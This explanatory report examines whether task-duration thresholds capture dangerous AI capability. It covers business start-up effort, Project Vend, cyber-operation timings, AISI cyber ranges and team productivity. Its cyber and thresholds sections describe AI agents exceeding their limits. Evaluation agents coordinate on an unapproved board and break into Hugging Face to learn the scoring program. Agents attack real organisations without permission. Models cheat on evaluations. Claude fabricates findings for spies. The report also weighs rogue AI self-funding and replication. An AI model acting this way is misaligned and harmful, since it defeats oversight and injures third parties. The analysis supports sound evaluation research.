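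### Counting the businesses that fail

Most attempts to start a business don't make a profit within six years. In the first Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics (PSED) survey, 200 people (30%) reported a new firm within seven years, while 468 had quit or were still trying. *Start-up Actions and Outcomes* (Reynolds, 2016) combined five such surveys, covering 2,500 start-ups in the United States, Australia, China and Sweden, and found that about one in three reached initial profits within six years.

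Any figure for "time to profitability" covers only the businesses that became profitable. Suppose three people each start a business. One makes a profit after 12 months, and the other two give up after 18. The average time to profitability is 12 months, but the three people spent a total of 48 months to produce one profitable business. The figure also depends on the length of the study, because a business that would have made its first profit in year eight counts as a failure in a six-year study.

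Reynolds notes that failed start-ups take less time and money each than successful ones, but more in total because there are so many of them. With two failures for every success, the total effort per profitable business must be two to three times the effort that went into that business. He also cites an analysis of two US surveys in which 80% of the time and money went into start-ups that were not profitable a year after they began. That would make the multiplier five, but some of those start-ups probably became profitable later.

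Solo founders in Campbell and De Nardi's sample, including some who would later give up, had worked 1,104 hours on average. If one in three succeeds, founders work a total of about 3,300 hours, or 20 working months, for each profitable business. This rough estimate could be too low, because the founders had not finished, or too high, because the survey overrepresented slow start-ups.

The right figure for N depends on what evaluators compare N with. METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, so the time spent on a successful business matches its time horizons more closely. But METR usually uses a 50% success rate, and people starting businesses succeed only about a third of the time. An AI that succeeded half the time would therefore succeed more often than the people in the surveys. Even an AI with a much lower success rate could be dangerous if it had the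 resources to keep trying.

Quitting early also reduces the time repeated attempts take. Reynolds found that people who made business plans tended to abandon their start-ups sooner, and he thinks this may be the main benefit of planning. An AI that recognised a hopeless business after 50 hours would need far fewer hours per success than these founders did, while one that kept working on hopeless businesses would need more.

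### Why operating a business has no fixed length

Depending on the definition, a business has started when it opens, makes its first sale or turns its first profit. Miller and Reynolds suggest using first sales as a firm's start date for most research, and say survival estimates vary widely partly because researchers choose different dates. Running the business afterwards has a weekly workload and a risk of failure, but no natural end and so no fixed total of hours.

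A business can take a lot of work even before it is established. Blade Consulting Corporation found that 32% of solo founders were working at least 35 hours a week on their start-ups. That is about 152 hours a month, close to METR's figure of 167. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to replace a full-time owner for about a month, but that is little evidence that it could keep the business alive for a year.

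Blade Consulting Corporation repeats a textbook estimate that 20–30% of new firms close in their first year, or about 2–3% a month. (It also says that "less than 80 percent" remain after six years, but by its own estimate that would already be true after about one year, so the figure is probably a misprint.) Survival statistics usually count only registered firms, so they leave out the many start-ups that fail before registering. They also cover small businesses in general, and online firms may close more often because they cost so little to abandon.

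An agent's chance of running a shop for a year depends heavily on whether the risk of ruin stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of running a shop for 167 hours of human work without a ruinous mistake. A year at 35 hours a week is 1,820 hours. METR's formula with β = 1 gives the agent a chance of 167/(167 + 1,820), or about 8%, of lasting the year. If the risk is instead the same in every hour, the year contains almost 11 periods of 167 hours, each with a 50% chance of ending the business, so the agent's chance is 0.5^10.9, or about 0.05%.

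The results differ by a factor of about 160 because METR's formula implies that the risk falls over time. This makes sense if some shops suit the agent and others don't, since an agent that has lasted six months is probably running one that suits it. A constant risk makes more sense if the main danger comes from outside, such as fraudsters who keep trying new tricks. Real businesses face both, so the chance of an agent like this lasting a year probably lies between these figures. It could be higher if the agent can recover from mistakes that would ruin a test task, since most mistakes in a real business only cost money.

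### Agents in charge of a shop

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tests this ability with Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. It developed the test because AI systems have limited economic use if they cannot work for days or weeks without human help. Andon Labs and Anthropic then tried the same thing with real goods and customers.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop started as a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent was given some money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It researched products on the web, set prices, answered customers on Slack (a workplace messaging service) and ordered stock from Andon Labs, which posed as a wholesaler. It could also hire Andon Labs'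 staff by the hour to restock the fridge. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it kept notes on things like cash flow.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Its biggest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

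Most of these decisions would take a person a few minutes at most. Models of the time could do much harder things than check what a cube costs before quoting a price. The agent had difficulty doing such short tasks correctly week after week and remembering what had gone wrong. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for its employee discount, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. A time horizon measured on separate tasks would not detect this problem.

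Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures, and a second phase largely supported this. In that phase, described in *Project Vend* (December 2025), the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could see what each item had cost, and could browse suppliers' websites. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

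Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

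The agents still needed a lot of human help. They had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Customers at Anthropic tried to trick the agents for fun, whereas a rogue business would face people trying to rob it or shut it down.

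Project Vend is also mostly a test of operating a business rather than starting one. People chose the type of business, found the premises, and supplied the first machine and a building full of customers. Within a year, the agents went from losing money to usually avoiding losses, with people fixing their tools as problems appeared. Both phases used models from 2025, and METR has since measured much longer time horizons, so newer agents may need less help. But the improvement came from the tools and procedures as well as the models, so it is hard to predict from time horizons alone.

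### Whether the income would pay for the computing

A business that makes a small profit could still earn too little to keep an AI running. Suppose the AI needs a server with eight data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100. An average month has 730 hours, so at a rental price of p dollars per processor-hour, the server costs 8 × 730 × p, or 5,840p dollars a month. The largest models may need two or more servers. Prices vary with the provider, the chip and the length of the contract, so the calculation below uses three assumed prices.

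The median solo founder in Blade Consulting Corporation's study expected the business to take in $25,000 in its first year and $90,000 in its fifth. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since the survey, so these are about $50,000 and $180,000 today. The figures appear to be revenue. If half is left after costs, the business earns about $2,100 a month in its first year and $7,500 a month in its fifth. These figures are based on founders' expectations, so they are probably too high, especially since most of the businesses would never make a profit.

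| Assumed rental price per processor-hour | Cost of the server per month | Businesses needed at $2,100 a month | Businesses needed at $7,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5,840 | 3 | 1 |
| $2 | $11,680 | 6 | 2 |
| $4 | $23,360 | 12 | 4 |

Project Vend gives a similar result. The chief executive agent set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter and a minimum margin of 50%. Meeting both would leave $2,500 a month before other costs. At $2 per processor-hour, renting the server full-time would take five such businesses. The agent reported revenue so far of $2,649.20, or 18% of the target, though much of the quarter may have remained.

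However, one server can process requests from many copies of a model at once, so it could run more than one business. If it could handle ten small businesses, each would need to earn only $1,168 a month at the middle price, well below the founders' first-year hopes. The AI could also rent the server only when it had work. At $16 an hour for all eight processors, $2,100 a month pays for about 131 hours. A full-time owner works about 152 hours a month, but agents are often several times faster than people, so a single business might pay for the computing it needs.

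Breaking even therefore depends less on the price of processors than on whether the agent can run several businesses at once, or one with little attention. If processors became cheaper to rent, breaking even would be easier without any improvement in the AI. The work would still take a human the same number of hours, so a duration threshold for rogue replication would not reflect the change.

The AI would also need money before its first business earned anything. If producing one profitable business takes 3,300 hours of human work, including failed attempts, computing at $16 an hour would cost about $53,000 for an agent working at human speed, or $13,000 for one four times as fast. Stock, fees and refunds would add to this. A human founder can live on savings or a salary during this period, whereas a rogue AI would have to steal the money, persuade someone to lend it, or earn it through other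 work. Getting the money would add time to the project that the hours in the business surveys don't include.

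## How long a multi-stage cyber operation takes

An AI system that cannot pay for its computing might break into other people's computers instead, or a person might direct an AI system to do so for money or espionage. Estimates of how long such an operation takes people range from under an hour to several person-years. Much of this variation comes from using different start and end points.

### Where each clock starts and stops

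The most precise times come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a contestant attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a piece of text hidden in it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured AI systems with METR's method and tested ten professional security experts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the research, gives human times of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours for one set of professional competition challenges and 2.4 to 4.6 hours for reproducing known flaws in real software.

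These times are short partly because someone else has chosen the target and made sure that a solution exists. They also apply only to experts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which people had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges. AI agents running Anthropic's 4.6 models later solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. An expert's time on such a task therefore doesn't show how many people could do it at all.

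Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks, do something closer to a real operation. But the contract usually fixes the length of the job, so the hours they work mostly reflect what the client bought.

The best-known figure for a whole attack on a simulated network is an estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a human expert would take an estimated 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI built.

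Real attackers often need an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. After finding a usable flaw, developers took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. One person working 40-hour weeks would work about 126 hours in that time, or three quarters of a working month.

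Companies that investigate break-ins can reconstruct the rest from the traces intruders leave. In its *2025 Active Adversary Report*, the security firm Sophos found a median of about three days between the start of an attack and the theft of data.

The largest figures come from reconstructions of state campaigns. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) estimated that five to ten core developers spent about six months on the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. That is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 hours, not counting testers and managers.

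In *APT1* (2013), another security firm, Mandiant, described a group that it linked to the Chinese military. The group had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006 and kept its access to a victim's network for 356 days on average. Mandiant thought the group employed dozens of operators and perhaps hundreds. If 50 operators worked full-time for seven years, each known victim took about two and a half person-years. This estimate depends on the assumed number of operators, and it would be lower if the group had many victims that Mandiant never found.

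| Work measured | Clock starts | Clock stops | Figure | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition challenge, Lyptus Research | Contestant receives the challenge | Contestant finds the hidden text | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours | Working time |
| Known software flaw, Lyptus Research | Expert receives the task | Expert reproduces the flaw | 2.4 to 4.6 hours | Working time |
| Simulated corporate network, AISI | Attacker already has access | Attacker controls the network | 20 hours | Estimated working time |
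| Data theft, Sophos | Attack begins | Data leaves the network | About 3 days | Calendar time |
| New exploit, Ablon and Bogart | Developer has a usable flaw | Exploit works | 22 days | Calendar time |
| Espionage access, Mandiant | Intruder gets in | Intruder's access ends | 356 days | Calendar time |
| Stuxnet, Symantec | Development begins | Malware is ready | 5,000 to 10,000 hours | Estimated working time of a team |

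### Preparation, reuse and waiting

The work between entry and theft can be quick because much of the effort comes earlier. Neither Sophos's three days nor AISI's 20 hours includes building the tools. If a 20-hour attack needs one new exploit that takes 126 hours to write, the total rises to 146 hours, and finding the flaw would add more.

Attackers can spread that development time over many targets. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits of this kind lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone publicly disclosed the flaw. An attacker who used the same exploit in ten operations would have spent about 13 hours developing it per operation. Many attackers build no new exploits and rely on flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

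Calendar time can also include long periods when the intruder does very little. A spy may keep quiet access for a year to collect new documents as they arrive. Criminals wait too, and Sophos found that attackers launched 83% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. An operation that lasts 356 days could therefore contain a few weeks of work or many months. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly distinguishes individual moves, which happen at network speed, from the operational and strategic levels of cyber conflict, which are slower.

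*Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, estimates that a complete operation takes an expert weeks or months of guided effort. That is compatible with the 20 hours if Irregular's operation includes preparation or a better-defended target. But one month could then be far too long a threshold for an attack on a weak network with existing tools, and far too short for another Stuxnet. A value of N for cyber operations has to specify the target's defences and the tools the attacker starts with.

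### The 32-step range

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network that evaluators build for practice attacks. It has about 20 computers in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control of it.

AISI's reports on the range give the 20 hours as AISI's own estimate, but do not explain how AISI arrived at it or describe a timed run in which a person completed the attack. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as METR's forecasts for untimed tasks. Twenty hours over 32 steps averages about 38 minutes per step, though some steps probably take much longer than others.

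Early in 2026, no model had completed the range. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. About two weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

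By summer, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The most capable succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, and the leading US models completed an average of 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 steps and succeeded once in 10 attempts. It did not refuse to carry out the attack, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

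If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap at least as wide as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear about a quarter of the time with ten attempts each. A single task also cannot establish a time horizon. Under METR's formula with β = 1, succeeding 6 times in 10 at a 20-hour task implies a 50% horizon of 30 hours, but the 95% interval for the success rate gives horizons from about 7 to 144 hours. That interval does not account for the possibility that this network suits the models unusually well or badly.

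The way models fail also casts doubt on length as the explanation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, reached step 7 with slightly less computing than any other model, then stalled at around step 11. If agents became less reliable as the hours passed, their failures would be spread along the chain. A common stopping point looks more like the effect of one hard step. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

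Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. No model finished until it had at least 30 million. A full run cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, whereas 20 hours of an expert's time would cost almost $2,900 at the rate Kwa and colleagues use. An attacker whose model succeeded in only one of every 10 full runs would still spend only about $850 per success.

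The network is a much easier target than a well-run company. It has neither active defenders nor the usual defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off a security alert. Its designers also made sure a path to the end exists. AISI concludes that the successful models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access, but it cannot say whether they could attack well-defended ones. Human experts might also take longer against active defenders, because they would have to work more slowly to stay hidden and might have to start again after getting caught. AISI has said it is building ranges with defenders, but its later results do not yet include one.

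### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of shorter tasks, each of which tests a particular skill on a self-contained system. Experts estimated how long the tasks would take people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the 50% horizon had grown from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months and described that as an upper bound.

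AISI has since timed people on more than a third of the tasks and now focuses on 80% reliability. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above the trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

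The tasks are almost too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI has few measurements of how long people take on those six, so the time horizon is least certain at the task lengths that matter most for a threshold. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model succeeded before counting the success.

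AISI originally limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier rate. The 14-hour estimate is slightly longer than the longest task AISI had described in May, so it relies on the fitted curve as well as on observed successes.

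The larger token limit also makes progress look faster. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would double every 2.9 months at the higher one. AISI found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. Hour-long tasks take millions of tokens and week-long tasks take billions, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

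*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that results with large computing budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, while results with small ones indicate what almost anyone could. A duration threshold for cyber operations therefore needs a stated computing budget as well as a success rate.

Independent estimates of AI cyber capability agree more closely on its rate of improvement than on its current level. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Peters gave models one try at each task and, as he acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. Lyptus Research, which used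 professional testers, reported a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at two million tokens. A tenfold disagreement about the level equals more than a year of progress at any of these rates, so two evaluators using the same threshold could conclude that it was crossed on dates more than a year apart.

### Real intrusions and the proposed thresholds

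In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

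The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was GPT-5's, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is less than a seventieth of a working month and about a ninth of the 20 hours that METR considered too short for its own threat models. It was barely inside the two-to-eight-hour range that Anthropic once used as an early checkpoint. So AI-assisted intrusions succeeded well before anyone had measured a model at a duration proposed as the danger point for autonomous AI.

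Those durations could still be right, because METR had excluded misuse by people, and the spies supplied much of what a long horizon is supposed to measure. They chose the targets, decided when to move from one stage to the next, and threw out false results, so the AI could do most of the work in shorter pieces. The relevant measure for misuse is how long an agent can work between human decisions. An attacker who is willing to make six decisions needs a much less capable agent than one who makes none.

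The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to set aside because no person directed it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the company's systems. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

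METR's tasks could not measure much beyond 16 hours in July, so nobody had measured a one-month horizon for any model. It was unclear whether the best models had passed 20 hours, though several of them had already completed AISI's 20-hour cyber range. AI acting without instructions therefore also caused harm before anyone had measured a model at METR's one-month milestone. That harm, a break-in at one company, was much smaller than the catastrophes that the milestone concerns, which involve a tenfold speed-up of AI research or a system that can support itself indefinitely.

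During AISI's own routine cyber testing, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they rely on). In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

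A time horizon measures what an agent can complete when someone assigns the task, so it could not have predicted any of this behaviour. It does not measure whether the agent will attack something nobody asked it to, or whether the evaluator's barriers will hold. A longer horizon makes such behaviour more dangerous, but an agent with a short horizon can still do damage if it reaches a poorly protected system.

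### Many agents and the one-person figure

If all 700 agents at Hugging Face had worked throughout the three days, they would have put in 50,400 agent-hours, or about 300 working months at human speed. The true total was probably far lower, since nobody has shown that they all worked continuously. The attack is also hard to express as one expert's time, because a lone expert would have worked differently and might have found a single weakness and ignored everything else.

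Using many agents helps most in the search for a way in, because each agent can examine a different system. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 in 200 chance of finding a weakness, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. Extra agents help less once an attacker is inside, when each step may depend on access gained in the previous one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget between separate attempts helps least on tasks where an agent works in an environment that keeps its state, as a computer network does. They tested this on software and mathematics tasks and did not include the cyber data, so the result may not apply exactly to cyber operations.

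The agents at Hugging Face also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could save hundreds of others the same work, and another agent could continue where the first had stopped. Testing agents separately on a benchmark cannot measure that advantage. Irregular describes a recent swarm that sustained an intrusion for several days and across several security boundaries, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack. One expert might have needed only hours to get past each boundary.

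The time one expert needs is still useful for the part of an operation that agents cannot divide. If that part takes an expert 20 hours and a single agent can complete it, adding agents mainly makes the attack faster or more reliable. If a single agent cannot complete it, a group might still succeed by pooling partial results. Failure by one agent is therefore weak evidence about what 700 can do, and evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous operation need to test agents in groups, with shared notes and a large total budget.

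## Person-hours, team size and calendar time

Six-month projects can differ in labour by a factor of almost 100. The median solo founder in the US start-up survey averaged four hours a week, or 104 hours over six months. One person working full-time would put in 1,002 hours, and ten developers, the top of Symantec's estimate for Stuxnet, would put in about 10,000.

Adding people does not shorten a project in proportion either. In Communications of the ACM (2019), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer writes that if a project needs three developers for a year, a company cannot hire 36 people and finish it in a month, although both plans add up to 36 person-months. This matters for a duration threshold because AI agents are easy to copy, so someone who can run one can often run dozens.

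### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* explains that newcomers have to learn about the work already done, and that the people who teach them get less done in the meantime.

Communication also takes time. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who can talk to each other, so 3 people form 3 pairs, 12 form 66, and 36 form 630.

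Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each colleague. A team of n people then has n × (41 − n) hours a week left for other work. Three people have 114 hours, 20 have 420, and 36 have only 180. Work that takes the team of three a year would take the team of 20 14 weeks and the team of 36 33 weeks. Real teams avoid much of this communication by splitting into groups that communicate through a few people, so the number of pairs is only an upper limit on how many pairs talk directly.

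Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) reports that Brooks still defended it as a rough approximation twenty years later. McConnell also cites a British study in which about half of the managers whose projects had overrun by more than 30% tried to rescue them by adding staff. Meyer (2019) thinks the law merely describes bad management, and points out in *A theorem of software engineering* that it covers only projects that are already late.

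There is more evidence on team size in general. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 open-source projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. It found that doubling a team reduced average output per person by 22–30%, if the developers' pattern of editing one another's code stayed the same. Total output would still rise by 40–56%. At those rates, going from three developers to 36 in Meyer's example would cut the time from a year to between 2.4 and 3.6 months, but raise the labour from 36 person-months to between 88 and 129.

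These figures probably overstate the productivity lost to coordination. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who changed the code within a 42-week period as a team member. Large open-source projects attract many people who contribute once and leave, which lowers the average output per person even if nobody slows anyone else down.

Some other studies found that output per person rises with team size. Colyer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, attributes one such result to counting commits, which are saved sets of changes of any size. Across 58 projects, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer measured how much each commit changed and found that larger teams produced less per person. All three also worked on the 2022 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

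QSM, which sells software for estimating projects, looked at large teams in its own database. Their projects did not take notably longer than average. Small projects took the industry's average time or less, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also cost three times the average for a 50,000-line system and almost eight times for a million-line one, and their software had more defects. Companies may have assigned large teams to projects that were already in trouble, which would make the teams look worse than they were. Even so, the evidence that large teams waste labour is stronger than the evidence that they cause delay.

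A team's person-hours therefore probably exceed the time one capable person would need. If the open-source figures applied to Stuxnet, each of ten developers would have produced 31–44% as much as a lone developer. The team's 10,000 hours would then correspond to 3,100–4,400 hours for a hypothetical person with all of the team's skills.

### Boehm's formulas for small projects

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), which estimates a project's labour and calendar time from the length of the program. The basic version for small teams is:

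effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

calendar months = 2.5 × effort^0.38

For a program of 16,000 lines, 16^1.05 is about 18.4, so the effort is about 44 person-months. Raising 44 to the power 0.38 gives about 4.2, so the project takes about 10.5 months. Dividing 44 person-months by 10.5 months gives an average team of about four people. At METR's 167 hours a month, they would work about 7,400 hours in total.

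Because of the exponents, doubling the length of the program slightly more than doubles the effort, while doubling the effort lengthens the project by only 30%. The calendar formula describes a typical schedule, in which larger projects normally get larger teams, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner the same program would be ready if the company hired more people.

Epoch AI's estimate for a program of about the same length is far lower. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs, Epoch AI says it believes a human engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours. Boehm's formula gives 11 to 92 times as many hours.

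Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between copying a program and developing one. The original program already settles how the copy should behave, and tests show when the copy is right. The engineer cannot see the original code, however, and, as Epoch AI points out, still has to devise a structure for the whole program. A team developing something new has to decide for itself how the program should behave, and may discover months later that some of those decisions were wrong. Boehm's figure also includes management and documentation.

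Tools account for some of the rest. Boehm based his formulas on projects from before 1981, when programmers had slower computers, fewer ready-made components and no web to search. Coordination probably explains less, because by the open-source figures, four people working together need at most about twice as many person-hours as one person working alone. Epoch AI's range is also a judgement that nobody has checked by timing an engineer on the whole task, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

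Someone who knew only that a dangerous program had 16,000 lines could therefore estimate N at either two weeks or almost four years of one person's work.

### Why METR counts one person's serial labour

METR describes its time horizon as a measure of serial human labour, in which each step depends on earlier ones, so extra workers cannot do the steps at the same time. METR has to count this way because total hours do not measure difficulty. In its example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand hours of work, but each problem still takes only an hour.

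Counting one person's labour works well for METR's self-contained tasks. But someone on a six-month project usually has to ask colleagues for information, wait for decisions, and change plans when another team's work arrives late. METR notes that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. An agent with a 1,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks could work alone for a long stretch but might still do badly at a 1,000-hour share of a team project.

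Human labour also doesn't fall in proportion as an agent's horizon grows. METR says that an agent with twice the horizon might need people to intervene half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated, so each would take longer to fix. Measuring the labour saved would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code themselves.

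Epoch AI has compared labour and calendar time more roughly. It used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each change that 41 core contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By these estimates, 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

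### METR's tabletop exercise

In 2026 METR held a tabletop exercise, a role-play of an imaginary situation, to find out how much faster its staff could work with better agents. One manager and two researchers played themselves for two hours, with their real priorities. Kwa, who ran the exercise, gave them imaginary agents with a 50% horizon of about 200 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 hours, roughly what METR expected to exist 12 to 18 months later. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had the AI of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

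Each turn represented half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players spent five minutes on a meeting and ten filling in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each simulated hour. When a task's result would be hard to verify, Kwa decided how well the agents had done. The players completed four turns, or two simulated days.

Most of them guessed that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026, finishing one to two weeks' work in two days. The horizon had grown about 17-fold, so Kwa calculated from the lower guess that the speed-up would be proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.39 (17^0.39 is about 3). The higher guess gives an exponent of 0.57. Each doubling of the horizon would then make the team 31% faster under the lower guess, or 48% faster under the higher one.

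The choice of exponent makes a large difference at METR's tenfold level. With an exponent of 0.39, the team would need a horizon of about 4,400 hours, or 26 working months, to work ten times as fast as in February 2026. With 0.57, it would need about 680 hours, or four working months. METR's tenfold level is relative to researchers without AI, so neither figure estimates it directly.

The exercise was a simulation and produced no evidence of an actual speed-up. The agents did not exist, nobody did the work, and the players rated their own imagined progress. Kwa warned that optimism might have inflated the guesses and that other teams would get different results. He found the players' experience of the simulated work more informative than the estimate.

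Because the agents carried out ideas almost immediately, the players spent most of their time understanding results or checking work. By the second simulated day, one researcher was spending all his time trying to understand what his colleagues' agents had built. This resembled the problem Brooks described in teams that add people, although this team had not hired anyone. The agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a program against a well-defined measure.

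Kwa then imagined a complete future project, a paper on whether AI models can work together to sabotage research. Kwa estimated that it would take about 42 days. The agents would work for about eight hours, not counting the time spent running experiments, and the rest would be about 1,000 serial hours of human work, experiments and review. Forty-two days contain 1,008 hours, so the 1,000 hours are elapsed time, including nights, and are not comparable with six of METR's 167-hour working months.

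In this imagined project, an agent takes three hours to build the experiment, which would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But running the tests on public models takes five days, adapting some of the models takes ten, and waiting for access to an unreleased model takes another ten, partly at the same time. The company that made the unreleased model then has 14 days to review the findings. Even if the agent worked instantly, the project would be less than 1% shorter. To be ten times faster, the project would have to finish in about four days, but the company's review alone takes more than three times as long.

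Under Amdahl's law, if a share s of a project's time cannot be shortened, the project can become at most 1/s times as fast.

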